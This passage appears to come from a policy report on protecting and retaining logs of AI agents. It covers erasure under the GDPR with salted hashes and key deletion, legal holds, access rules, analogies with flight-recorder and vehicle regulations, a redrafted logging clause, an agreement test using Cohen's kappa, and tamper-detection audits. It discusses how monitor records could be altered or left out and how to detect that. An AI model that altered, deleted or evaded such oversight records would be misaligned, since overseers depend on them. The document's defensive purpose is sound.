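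The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. A company therefore can't refuse a request from someone who has a right to deletion on the grounds that its log is append-only.

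The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists several exceptions to this right, including when a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum gives companies with high-risk systems a fairly clear legal obligation. Beyond six months, they have to rely on the Act's vaguer requirement of an "appropriate" period. The CEN standard will be voluntary, so following it may help a company argue that a longer period is appropriate, but is unlikely to count as a legal obligation by itself.

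CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers six months to a year enough for most logs (*Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021 portant adoption d’une recommandation*, 2021). When a company needs logs to deter and investigate misuse of high-risk data, CNIL accepts up to three years in the most common cases. It accepts longer periods for legal duties, disputes or analysis after an attack. A company must document its reasons for a longer period and can't justify it solely by the time limit for prosecuting misuse of the data.

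The CNIL recommendation isn't binding, and it mainly concerns logs of people's access to data, so it applies to agent traces only by analogy. Retention periods also differ between countries. The Swiss data protection authority, EDÖB, describes a rule that requires certain logs of personal-data processing to be kept for at least a year, which is the maximum of the usual French range.

A company can avoid some of the conflict by recording less. CNIL recommends that a log entry identify the person who acted, the time, the operation and the data concerned, without copying the data itself. A copy in a log may survive after the company deletes the original. For the payroll read, the entry would name the file but leave out the salaries. This won't always work, because an investigator may need the exact words of a prompt or a model's reasoning.

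### Deleting the key and keeping the chain

If a company erases an entry from an ordinary hash chain, a checker can no longer verify the fingerprints that depend on it, and a lawful deletion looks like tampering. The company can avoid this by chaining a salted hash of the content in place of the content itself. A salt is a long random number that the company adds before computing a hash. For each entry, the company would:

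1. Generate a random salt, s, and a random encryption key, k.
2. Compute a hash of the salt and the content, m: d = H(s || m).
3. Encrypt the salt and the content together, and store the result outside the chain.
4. Add to the chain only d and any fields that identify nobody, such as the entry number and time.
5. Keep k in a separate system that allows deletion.
6. When erasure is due, delete k and any unencrypted copies of the salt or content.

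The salt matters because personal data is often easy to guess. Suppose an entry contains only "A. Keller, salary 52,000". Someone who has an unsalted hash and knows the name could try every salary from 20,000 to 200,000 in steps of 100, which takes 1,801 guesses. With a random 32-byte salt, they would have 2^256 possible salts to try for each salary.

One 32-byte key per response would take up no more space than the coding company's fingerprints. But one key isn't enough if the content concerns several people. Deleting the payroll result's key to erase one employee's row would also erase the other 211 rows, so each row would need its own key.

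After the company deletes the key, the hash stays in the chain and the rest of the log can still pass its checks:

| Question | Can the company still prove it? |
|---|---|
| Did an entry exist at this position before the anchor? | Yes |
| Are the other entries unchanged and in their original order? | Yes |
| What time did the log give for this entry? | Yes, if the time was outside the encrypted part |
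| What did the agent read or write? | No |
| Is a copy that somebody produces later genuine? | No, because nobody has the salt |

Erasure requires that the company no longer be able to confirm that a leaked copy is genuine, because otherwise the hash would still be linked to a person.

Under the EDPB guidelines, personal data is still personal data after it has been encrypted or hashed with a salt. Once a company deletes the salt, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", if the salt was well chosen and never leaked and nobody has broken the hash function. The guidelines also allow an entry that has become anonymous to stay in a chain so that people can verify the other entries. Whether an entry is anonymous depends on the facts, including whether its remaining fields identify anyone, so a staff member's user name, for instance, belongs in the encrypted part.

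The EDPB doesn't recommend this design for general use. It advises against putting plain, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, and suggests other tools where strong integrity isn't needed. If some trace of the data has to go on the chain, it prefers a form that mainly proves the data existed, such as a keyed hash. Parts of the guidelines exclude chains that a single organisation creates and controls for itself, and most company logs would probably fall into that category. The guidelines' reasoning about hashes is still a sensible guide, especially if a company anchors its log on a public blockchain. In that case it should publish only the root of a Merkle tree.

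A perfectly hiding commitment is a stronger alternative to a salted hash. For any content an attacker might guess, some random value would produce the same commitment, so after deletion even someone with unlimited computing power can't learn anything about the content from the commitment left in the chain. Encrypted content has no such guarantee. The EDPB warns that future techniques, including quantum computers, may break today's encryption, so the company should delete the encrypted content as well as the key. If the content is in write-once storage, the lock should expire by the end of the retention period.

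A dishonest company could also use key deletion to destroy evidence and claim it was protecting privacy. Each deletion should need two people's approval and leave an anchored entry with the entry number, the reason and the approvers. An auditor can then compare these entries with the requests the company received, and question it if, for example, it deleted 400 keys in a week "at the request of the people concerned" but received only three requests.

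### Legal holds after an incident

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that an investigation or dispute may need. If the hospital imposes one on 10 October, its ordinary retention period needs to cover only the nine months until somebody noticed the harm, plus some time to react. The hold then keeps the records while investigators attribute the harm.

The hold has to start when there is a reason to investigate. If the hospital waits for proof that the AI system caused the delay, the logs that could provide it may already be gone. A rule could name specific triggers, such as a serious complaint, a high-severity alert or a regulator's request. The hold must also cover old model checkpoints and encryption keys, because an encrypted log can't be read without its key.

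A narrow hold can miss most of the evidence. If OpenAI had held only the transcripts from its first search after the Hugging Face attack and let the rest expire, the missing ones would have been gone before METR could ask for them. It is safer to hold the records of every run from the relevant period at first, and release them from the hold as investigators rule them out.

A hold can justify keeping personal data after someone asks to have it erased, but only while the company needs that data for the claim or legal duty. The hospital should record who imposed the hold, what it covers and when somebody will review it. Once the hold ends, any overdue deletion should go ahead.

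The law sometimes requires deletion during an investigation. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images generally need authorisation within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. The police file must still document each use. A log with deletable keys suits this rule well, since the record of the search can remain without the images.

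### Who may read the records

Few people need to read a protected log. CNIL (2024) recommends keeping logs out of reach of the people whose activity they record. The Swiss rule allows access only for people who check compliance with data protection law or maintain data security, and only for those purposes. CNIL's example of punishable misuse is an employer using security logs to count employees' working hours. A developer may be similarly tempted to train its next model on prompts it kept for safety investigations.

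With the encrypted design, an auditor can check the chain every day without reading the content. Reading it would require a key that, for example, a security manager and a privacy officer must release together. Each time they release the key, an entry should record who read what, when and why. That entry should be anchored, because someone who leaked a transcript would want to remove it. The entry can also become evidence of what the company knew. If a manager opened the transcript of a failed safety test the day before launch, the company can hardly claim that nobody had seen it.

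### Records split between companies

*Authorization Architectures* points out that the person who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may belong to different parties. Their records are then split too. In the hospital example, the split might look like this:

| Holder | Records | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|
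| Hospital (deployer) | Referral, displayed rank, staff member's decision | 24 months |
| Developer (provider) | Score, threshold, model version | 6 months |
| Cloud host | Sign-ins and changes to stored files | 90 days |

Nine months later, the hospital can show that the referral ranked low but not why, and nobody can check who had access to the stored files that day. The AI Act may not prevent this, because providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A cloud host that only stores the files is unlikely to be either a provider or a deployer.

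Contracts can fill the gap. They should set one minimum retention period for all parties, give each run a number that appears in everyone's records, and require each party to freeze its records when another sends notice of a hold. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must already inform the provider immediately under Article 26, so it can send the hold notice at the same time. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, has found that mid-sized companies often have retention policies but lack proof that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A simple test is to pick a run from nine months ago and ask all three parties to produce their records of it.

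Erasure needs the same coordination. If the hospital deletes its key but the developer has an unencrypted copy, the patient's data still exists. According to VDE's summary, the draft ISO/IEC standard requires outsiders who receive logs to guarantee that they will delete the logs when they no longer need them. One advantage of split records is that no single company can falsify all of them.

### Narrow or broad logging

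Privacy advocates can argue that the safest data is data nobody recorded, because it can't leak or be put to another use later. Logging is also a way to monitor the staff who use a system, as CNIL notes, and a large collection of logs attracts attackers. CNIL applies this thinking to the inspection of employees' encrypted web traffic. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it recommends that employers not keep the content of requests unless they detect something malicious, and that they leave traffic to banking, healthcare and public-service sites encrypted. An equivalent rule for agents would keep the basic fields of every tool call but save the full text only after an alert. Almost all of the coding company's 10 million daily responses will never matter to an investigation, but storing their full text would expose every customer to the risk of a leak.

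Investigators can reply that a company that saves full text only after an alert will lose much of what they need, for the reasons in section 4. GCSB, New Zealand's communications-security agency, stresses that logs need enough detail and history to be useful in an investigation. OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to give relevant logs to cybersecurity officials and the FBI on request, and calls this sharing critical to defending government systems. Broad logs can also help the people whose data they contain, such as a patient who needs to prove why her appointment was late.

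Encryption makes broad logging safer, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because a company that holds the keys can still read the text, and a court may be able to order it to. The investigators' case seems strongest for short-term storage, when nobody yet knows which runs matter. The privacy case gets stronger with time, as fewer undiscovered incidents remain and the store of personal data grows. That favours keeping the full text of every run for a limited period and the less sensitive fields for longer. For the coding company, a reasonable schedule might be:

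| Record | Ordinary period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts, replies, reasoning and tool results | 6 months, encrypted | Most useful soon after a run, and most harmful if leaked |
| Tool-call fields, approvals and alerts, with names encrypted | 1 year, or up to 3 with a written reason | Show what happened without most of the personal data |
| Release tests | While customers use the version, plus 2 years | Usually contain little personal data |
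| Versions, settings, clocks and signing keys | As long as any record they explain | Other records are hard to interpret without them |
| Entries showing who read or deleted a record | 2 years after the reading or deletion | Misuse may come to light late |

The six-month period for full text is based on the assumption that a coding agent's mistakes usually surface within weeks. The hospital's mistakes take longer to surface, so it would need to keep the full text for at least a year, and to document its reasons before it starts logging patients' data.

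## Writing the clause and testing whether readers agree on it

After choosing the records, the strength of protection and the retention periods, a rule-writer has to put those choices into words that an engineer and an auditor will read the same way. Rules for aircraft, automated cars and industrial machinery already name some of the data that companies have to record, and their history shows how well naming data in a rule works.

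### Flight recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The US rule for large turbine-powered airliners, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 measurements, or "parameters". They range from time and airspeed to the position of each thrust reverser, and an appendix sets the accuracy and sampling interval for each parameter. The number an airline must record depends mainly on when the aircraft was built. For example, airlines must record the first 88 on aircraft made after 19 August 2002.

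Many parameters apply only "when an information source is installed", so the rule doesn't force an airline to add a sensor. A rule on AI records could similarly require a company to protect probe scores if it computes them, without requiring it to use probes.

For several groups of older aircraft, eCFR also requires the airline to record every additional parameter whose source is already connected to the recording system, as far as the system has capacity. Two inspectors can check whether a source is connected without arguing about whether the parameter is relevant. The paragraph on aircraft built after August 2002 has a longer list of parameters but no such catch-all.

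The list of parameters that flight recorders must record has grown. Amendments in 1987 required 6, 11 or 17 parameters, depending on the aircraft's date, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In February 1995 the accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board asked for more after accidents involving two Boeing 737s, according to the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997). The recorders on both aircraft lacked data that the investigators needed.

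The FAA acknowledged that missing information had hampered investigations well beyond the 737, and aimed to include every parameter airlines could collect cost-effectively. Even so, the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) had to add more. The 737 additions now in the rule cover the forces pilots apply to the controls, the yaw damper (which steadies the aircraft's side-to-side motion) and a standby rudder valve. Airlines had until February 2011 to comply, 16 years after the investigators' 1995 request. An AI rule that took as long to update would be useless for most of that time.

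Long lists also contain mistakes. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* (2003) fixes an earlier correction that cited the wrong section in the entry for parameter 15.

### Automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN commission UNECE, covers cars that can stay in their lane without the driver steering. It requires each car to have a data storage system that records 16 kinds of event, including switching the automated system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre, and detecting a collision. Each entry must include a code for the event, the reason where one applies, the date, and a time accurate to within one second. The software version in use must also be identifiable.

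The automated system may become active only if the storage system is working. An equivalent rule for AI agents would prevent a run from starting while its log is down. Compliance with that rule is easier to check than compliance with a general duty to keep the log running.

The list includes little about what the car's sensors observed. If the car hits a cyclist without detecting the collision, it need not record a "detected collision". The EU AI Act's list for face recognition has the same weakness. The car list's purpose may partly explain the gap. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a UN working party thought the data could be used to decide liability but did not regard that as the main goal.

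UNECE leaves retention largely to national law. When storage is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first, and a footnote suggests that 2,500 timestamps correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. Because UNECE leaves the retention period open, the UK's vehicle approval authority, the VCA, asks manufacturers to state theirs, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

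Committees amend the list, sometimes one word at a time. The minutes record a proposal to replace "procedure" with "manoeuvre" in the wording on aborted lane changes. If the manoeuvre is only part of the procedure, that changes which aborted lane changes need an entry. As of May, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) still listed proposals to amend the regulation. A broader UN regulation on automated driving will need its own list, and *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes technical work on what that list should contain.

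### Machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical to a machine's compliance with safety requirements, and to protect them "adequately" from corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, so nobody has to decide whether a change was authorised before logging it. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

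The regulation comes closest to covering AI logs in its rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Their manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but the regulation doesn't list which data to record.

CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard from CEN's sister body for electrical equipment, lists five kinds of intervention, including changes to safety settings and to software that displays safety instructions. At a minimum, the evidence must show the type of intervention, allow people to correlate events, and include any deletion of the log file. The draft does not require manufacturers to log an intervention that leaves the listed data unchanged, or an ordinary safety stop, such as when someone breaks a light beam.

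An auditor can see that a stated exclusion was deliberate, but the exclusion can still be unwise. If an intruder tries fifty times to change a speed limit and fails each time, the listed data never change, so the draft apparently requires no log entry. The minimum evidence also leaves out who made a change. The draft addresses the regulation's five-year log of interventions but not the one-year record of a self-evolving machine's decisions.

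The wording on protection is weaker than the list. CENELEC grades protection for the machine's safety functions from level 0 to level 3, and level 3 requires regular cryptographic checks of the software. For the logs, it only requires manufacturers to secure them "properly" and restrict deletion to an authorised procedure. UNECE requires "adequate protection against manipulation". An AI rule could borrow from these lists, but it would need its own wording on protection.

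The public consultation on the CENELEC draft closed in February 2026, and the draft had not become a published standard. One advantage of leaving the list to a standard is that the committee can revise it without amending the regulation.

### When precision pays

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is settled before people act, from standards, whose content a court or official settles afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (This is a different use of "standard" from the technical documents above.)

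Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how often people have to apply the law. Suppose a detailed list of records costs $400,000 more to write than "logs relevant to safety", and the vague wording adds $2,000 in legal and engineering time each time a company has to classify a record. The list would recover its extra cost after 200 decisions, which ten companies making 20 decisions each would reach in a year. A detailed list can therefore save money even if the rule covers few companies.

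Kaplow's other main argument is that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This matters particularly for logs, because if a court decides after an incident that a company should have protected the monitor scores, it can punish the company, but the original scores may be gone.

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) assesses a rule by three qualities: whether its words have a widely agreed meaning, whether people can apply it without too much effort, and whether it produces the results its author wanted. A rule that grounds commercial pilots at 60 scores well on the first two, but it grounds some safe pilots and lets some unsafe younger ones fly. A rule that grounds anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" sounds closer to the goal, but people will disagree about whom it covers.

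Diver expects clear wording to be especially valuable for offences that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing. Leaving a record unprotected is also easy to conceal, since few outsiders see a company's storage settings. He also expects large groups with different interests to choose vague wording because they have less to agree on. That may help explain phrases such as "properly secured" in standards that committees write.

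How detailed a rule is and whether its content is set before or after the event are separate matters, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats them under separate headings. A rule set in advance can have one line or 91 parameters. The usual objection to a precise rule is that it covers some things it shouldn't and misses others it should, but a fair comparison is between a detailed list and an equally careful judgement after the event. A regulator may not have the time or evidence to make such a judgement for every company.

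A more serious risk is that companies will protect only what is on the list. Scholars who apply behavioural science to law question whether people always respond rationally to legal wording. A busy engineer may treat the list as the whole duty, even if the next paragraph contains a broader test. A dishonest company could move revealing details from a listed log to an unlisted one.

### Four ways to draft the rule

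| Form | Example | Where readers should agree | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "Protect tool calls, approvals and alerts" | Nearly everywhere | Misses new kinds of record |
| Purpose test | "Protect any record whose change could alter a decision to pause the agent" | Obvious cases | Companies settle hard cases in their own favour |
| List plus purpose test | The two examples above together | On the listed records | Companies ignore the test |
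| List kept by a regulator or standards body | "Protect the records on the regulator's current list" | Nearly everywhere, if they use the same version | The list falls behind the technology |

For AI records, the best choice is probably a list that a regulator can amend, combined with a purpose test for anything not yet on it. The list handles the common cases with little effort, and the test makes it harder for a company to defend an obvious omission. To discourage companies from ignoring the test, the rule can require them to report each year which records they added because of it. Regulators would then have reason to question a company that reports no additions for three years while giving its agents new tools.

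The regulator should also set a deadline for adopting each new version of the list. Under the 1997 changes, airlines could wait until an older aircraft's next heavy maintenance check, but no later than August 2001, because the changes required installing equipment. An AI company can often change its logging with a software update, so a few weeks may be enough.

### Redrafting a vague sentence

The original clause reads "Logs relevant to safety shall be appropriately protected." Diver warns that a list of factors adds little clarity if the rule doesn't define them or state how much each one counts. If the clause added "taking into account the agent's autonomy, its access to data and the severity of possible harm", two engineers could consider all three factors and still disagree about the 0.91 score. The redraft below is for the coding company and uses its earlier protection levels and retention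 periods.

**Record types.**

> 1. The developer shall protect: (a) tool calls; (b) approvals of agents' actions; (c) monitor alerts and reviewers' decisions; (d) release tests, including failed and discarded runs; (e) changes to versions, alert thresholds and logging settings; (f) clock and signing-key records.

With the list, readers no longer have to decide whether a successful file read is "relevant". Under the list, a failed test also counts, even if the developer later passed it.

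**Fields.**

> 2. Each tool-call entry shall show the agent, the authoriser, the times of the request and result, the arguments, the result, the policy decision and the software versions. If a field is empty, the entry shall give the reason.

Without this paragraph, a developer could comply by recording only "tool called". Its last sentence adapts an idea from UN Regulation 160 on vehicle crash recorders. In the European Union's published text, if a value is missing because a sensor failed, the recorder must store the failure. Applying the same rule to AI logs lets a reader tell whether an approval is missing because none was needed or because the approval server was down. The other record types would need similar lists of fields.

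**Unlisted records.**

> 3. The developer shall also protect any other record if altering or losing it could change a decision to release, restrict, pause, report or investigate the system. The developer, auditor or regulator may show that a record meets this test by naming the decision, the claim behind it and the change to the record that would make the claim misleading.

"Could change a decision" would cover almost anything if a reader only had to imagine an unlikely accident. The second sentence therefore requires a specific explanation. An auditor could write one for the monitor score, using the overnight-work example from section 3, but would struggle to write one for an ordinary temperature reading.

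**Protection level.**

> 4. No account available to an AI agent shall be able to change or delete these records. At least once an hour, the developer shall send the appointed auditor a fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the records in paragraph 1. For other records, the developer may hold the fingerprint itself.

This wording replaces "appropriately" with actions that leave evidence, so the auditor knows whether the 10:00 fingerprint arrived. It also makes clear that encryption alone isn't enough and that an outsider must be able to detect changes to the six listed records.

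**Retention.**

> 5. The developer shall keep records (a) to (c) for one year after the run ends, or for up to three years with a written reason. It shall keep release tests while customers use the version and for two years afterwards. It shall keep records (e) and (f) for as long as it keeps any record they explain. It shall keep other records for six months, or longer with a written reason. A serious complaint, a high-severity alert or a regulator's request suspends deletion of related records.

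The developer can now work out the deletion date of each record, and the last sentence settles when a legal hold begins.

**Responsible party.**

> 6. The developer shall name an employee responsible for each record type. If another company holds the record, the developer shall obtain that company's written agreement to meet paragraphs 4 and 5.

The original sentence required that logs "shall be protected" without naming who had to protect them. Paragraph 6 makes the developer responsible even if a cloud host deletes access logs after 90 days. It also gives the auditor a particular person to question.

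**Documented exclusions.**

> 7. Before the system enters use, the developer shall give the auditor a list of every other type of record the system produces, with a reason for leaving each one out. The list shall cover each data store separately.

An auditor can now tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The second sentence stops the developer from grouping many databases under a vague heading such as "miscellaneous system data".

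**Review trigger.**

> 8. The developer shall review both lists every year. It shall also review them within 30 days after an agent gains a new tool or permission, or after an investigator asks for an unprotected record.

This would have covered the invoice agent when somebody gave it access to the shared drive. An annual review alone could have left the new file paths off the list for months.

The clause names three of the five test records from section 2: the tool-call log, the failed evaluation run and the threshold change. It covers the monitor score if the company relies on the monitor for a safety decision, and stored activations if researchers used them as evidence in a release test. An auditor can check both conditions in the company's own documents.

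A drawback is that the clause has grown from eight words to several hundred. People could also still disagree about parts of it, such as what counts as a "serious" complaint, so the drafter needs to find out how real readers use it.

### The agreement test

Diver suggested giving hypothetical cases to a sample of a rule's readers and measuring how often they agree with each other, how often they give the answer the rule's author wanted, and how long they take.

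To test the clause, the drafter could describe 100 record types from real or realistic systems and ask two people to mark each one "protect" or "leave out". One might work for a developer and the other for an auditor. Neither should have helped write the clause, and they shouldn't discuss their answers. They should also note which paragraph of the clause they relied on for each answer.

The percentage of matching answers is a misleading measure, because two people who toss coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

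κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Vague sentence | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 30 | 45 |
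| Both say no | 30 | 45 |
| Only reviewer A says yes | 20 | 5 |
| Only reviewer B says yes | 20 | 5 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In both columns, each reviewer says yes to 50 of the 100 records. By chance, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the records and no to another 25%, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2 for the vague sentence and (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8 for the redrafted clause.

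A hundred records is enough to separate these two results. If the records were a random sample, the 95% range for kappa would be roughly 0.0 to 0.4 for the vague sentence and 0.7 to 0.9 for the clause. A hundred wouldn't be enough to tell a kappa of 0.75 from one of 0.80.

If the sample of records is poorly chosen, the score may reflect the sample more than the clause's wording. Suppose the reviewers both say yes to 90 of 100 records and disagree on the other ten, with each saying yes to five. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The sample therefore needs a reasonable number of records that the clause should leave out, along with plenty of borderline cases.

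The disagreements are more useful than the score because they show which wording to fix. If 25 of the 40 disagreements under the vague sentence concern telemetry, the drafter can start by clarifying how the sentence applies to telemetry. The drafter should then test the new wording on new records, preferably with new reviewers, because the original reviewers may remember what they discussed. The same test can check whether readers choose the same protection level and deletion date.

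Reviewers can agree on how to apply a clause even when the clause is bad. Diver gives the example of a rule that bars anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from being a pilot, which is easy to apply but undesirable. The drafter should therefore write down the intended answers beforehand and compare the reviewers' answers with them. If both reviewers leave out the threshold change, they agree perfectly, but the clause has failed for one of the most important records.

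The time reviewers take per record also matters. At three minutes a record, each reviewer needs five hours for the whole set. If a record takes half an hour, engineers are unlikely to use the clause properly at work, even if the reviewers agree closely.

### Checks an assessor can run

Agreement on paper doesn't show that a company follows the clause. An assessor can test this in four ways.

**Tracing a past decision.** The assessor, not the company, picks a decision from the past year, such as a release or a choice by staff to let the agent continue after an alert. The company then has two working days to produce the claims behind the decision and the records behind each claim. The assessor checks the records against the auditor's fingerprints and asks someone outside the team to interpret them, because an intact log is little help if nobody remembers what "rule 12" allowed. The flight-recorder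 rule (eCFR) similarly requires airlines to keep the documentation needed to convert recorded data into usable units.

To test whether tampering is detected, the assessor creates a labelled test run, tells the auditor about it, and waits for the next hourly fingerprint. Someone with administrator access then changes a score, deletes an alert and inserts a false approval. The assessor records which changes the company or auditor notices, how long that takes and whom they tell. The assessor should also try to change an entry using the agent's own account, and the system should refuse the change.

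The rule has to permit this test, or the assessor would be tampering by running it. Aviation rules already let airlines erase up to an hour of recorded data to test a recorder, provided they erase the oldest data. A dedicated test run is safer because it doesn't alter real evidence.

A few successful detections prove little. A system that catches 80% of changes would catch ten out of ten about 11% of the time. To have less than a 5% chance of passing a system that catches 90%, the assessor would need to make 29 changes and pass the system only if the company notices all of them.

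To find gaps, the assessor compares the log with an independent record and looks for missing entry numbers, quiet periods and empty fields. Each gap needs an explanation recorded when it happened. An outage entry made at 02:10 is much better evidence than an engineer's recollection six months later. The assessor can also switch off logging on a test system to see whether a new agent run still starts.

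To check the exclusions, the assessor compares the lists of protected and excluded records with an inventory of data stores taken from the company's storage system. If the inventory has 140 stores, with 60 on the protected list and 70 on the excluded list, the company has to account for the other ten. The assessor then picks several excluded records and tries to complete the explanation in paragraph 3 for each. If that is easy, the company's reason for excluding the record was probably weak. The assessor should also check that the company wrote each reason before the AI system went into use.

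### Signs of a failing specification

Some problems show up in ordinary use, before a formal assessment:

- Two teams in the same company classify the same record differently.
- Engineers ask a lawyer about every new record, which suggests that the list is too short or its terms are unclear.
- The list hasn't changed for two years, although the agents have gained new tools.
- Investigators keep asking for records that the company left out.
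- The company gives the same reason, such as "not safety-relevant", for every exclusion.
- Useful details start to appear in unlisted records, while the listed logs become shorter.
- The checking program has never reported a problem, and nobody has tested it with a deliberate change.
- The company can produce every record on the list but can't use them to explain a recent safety decision.
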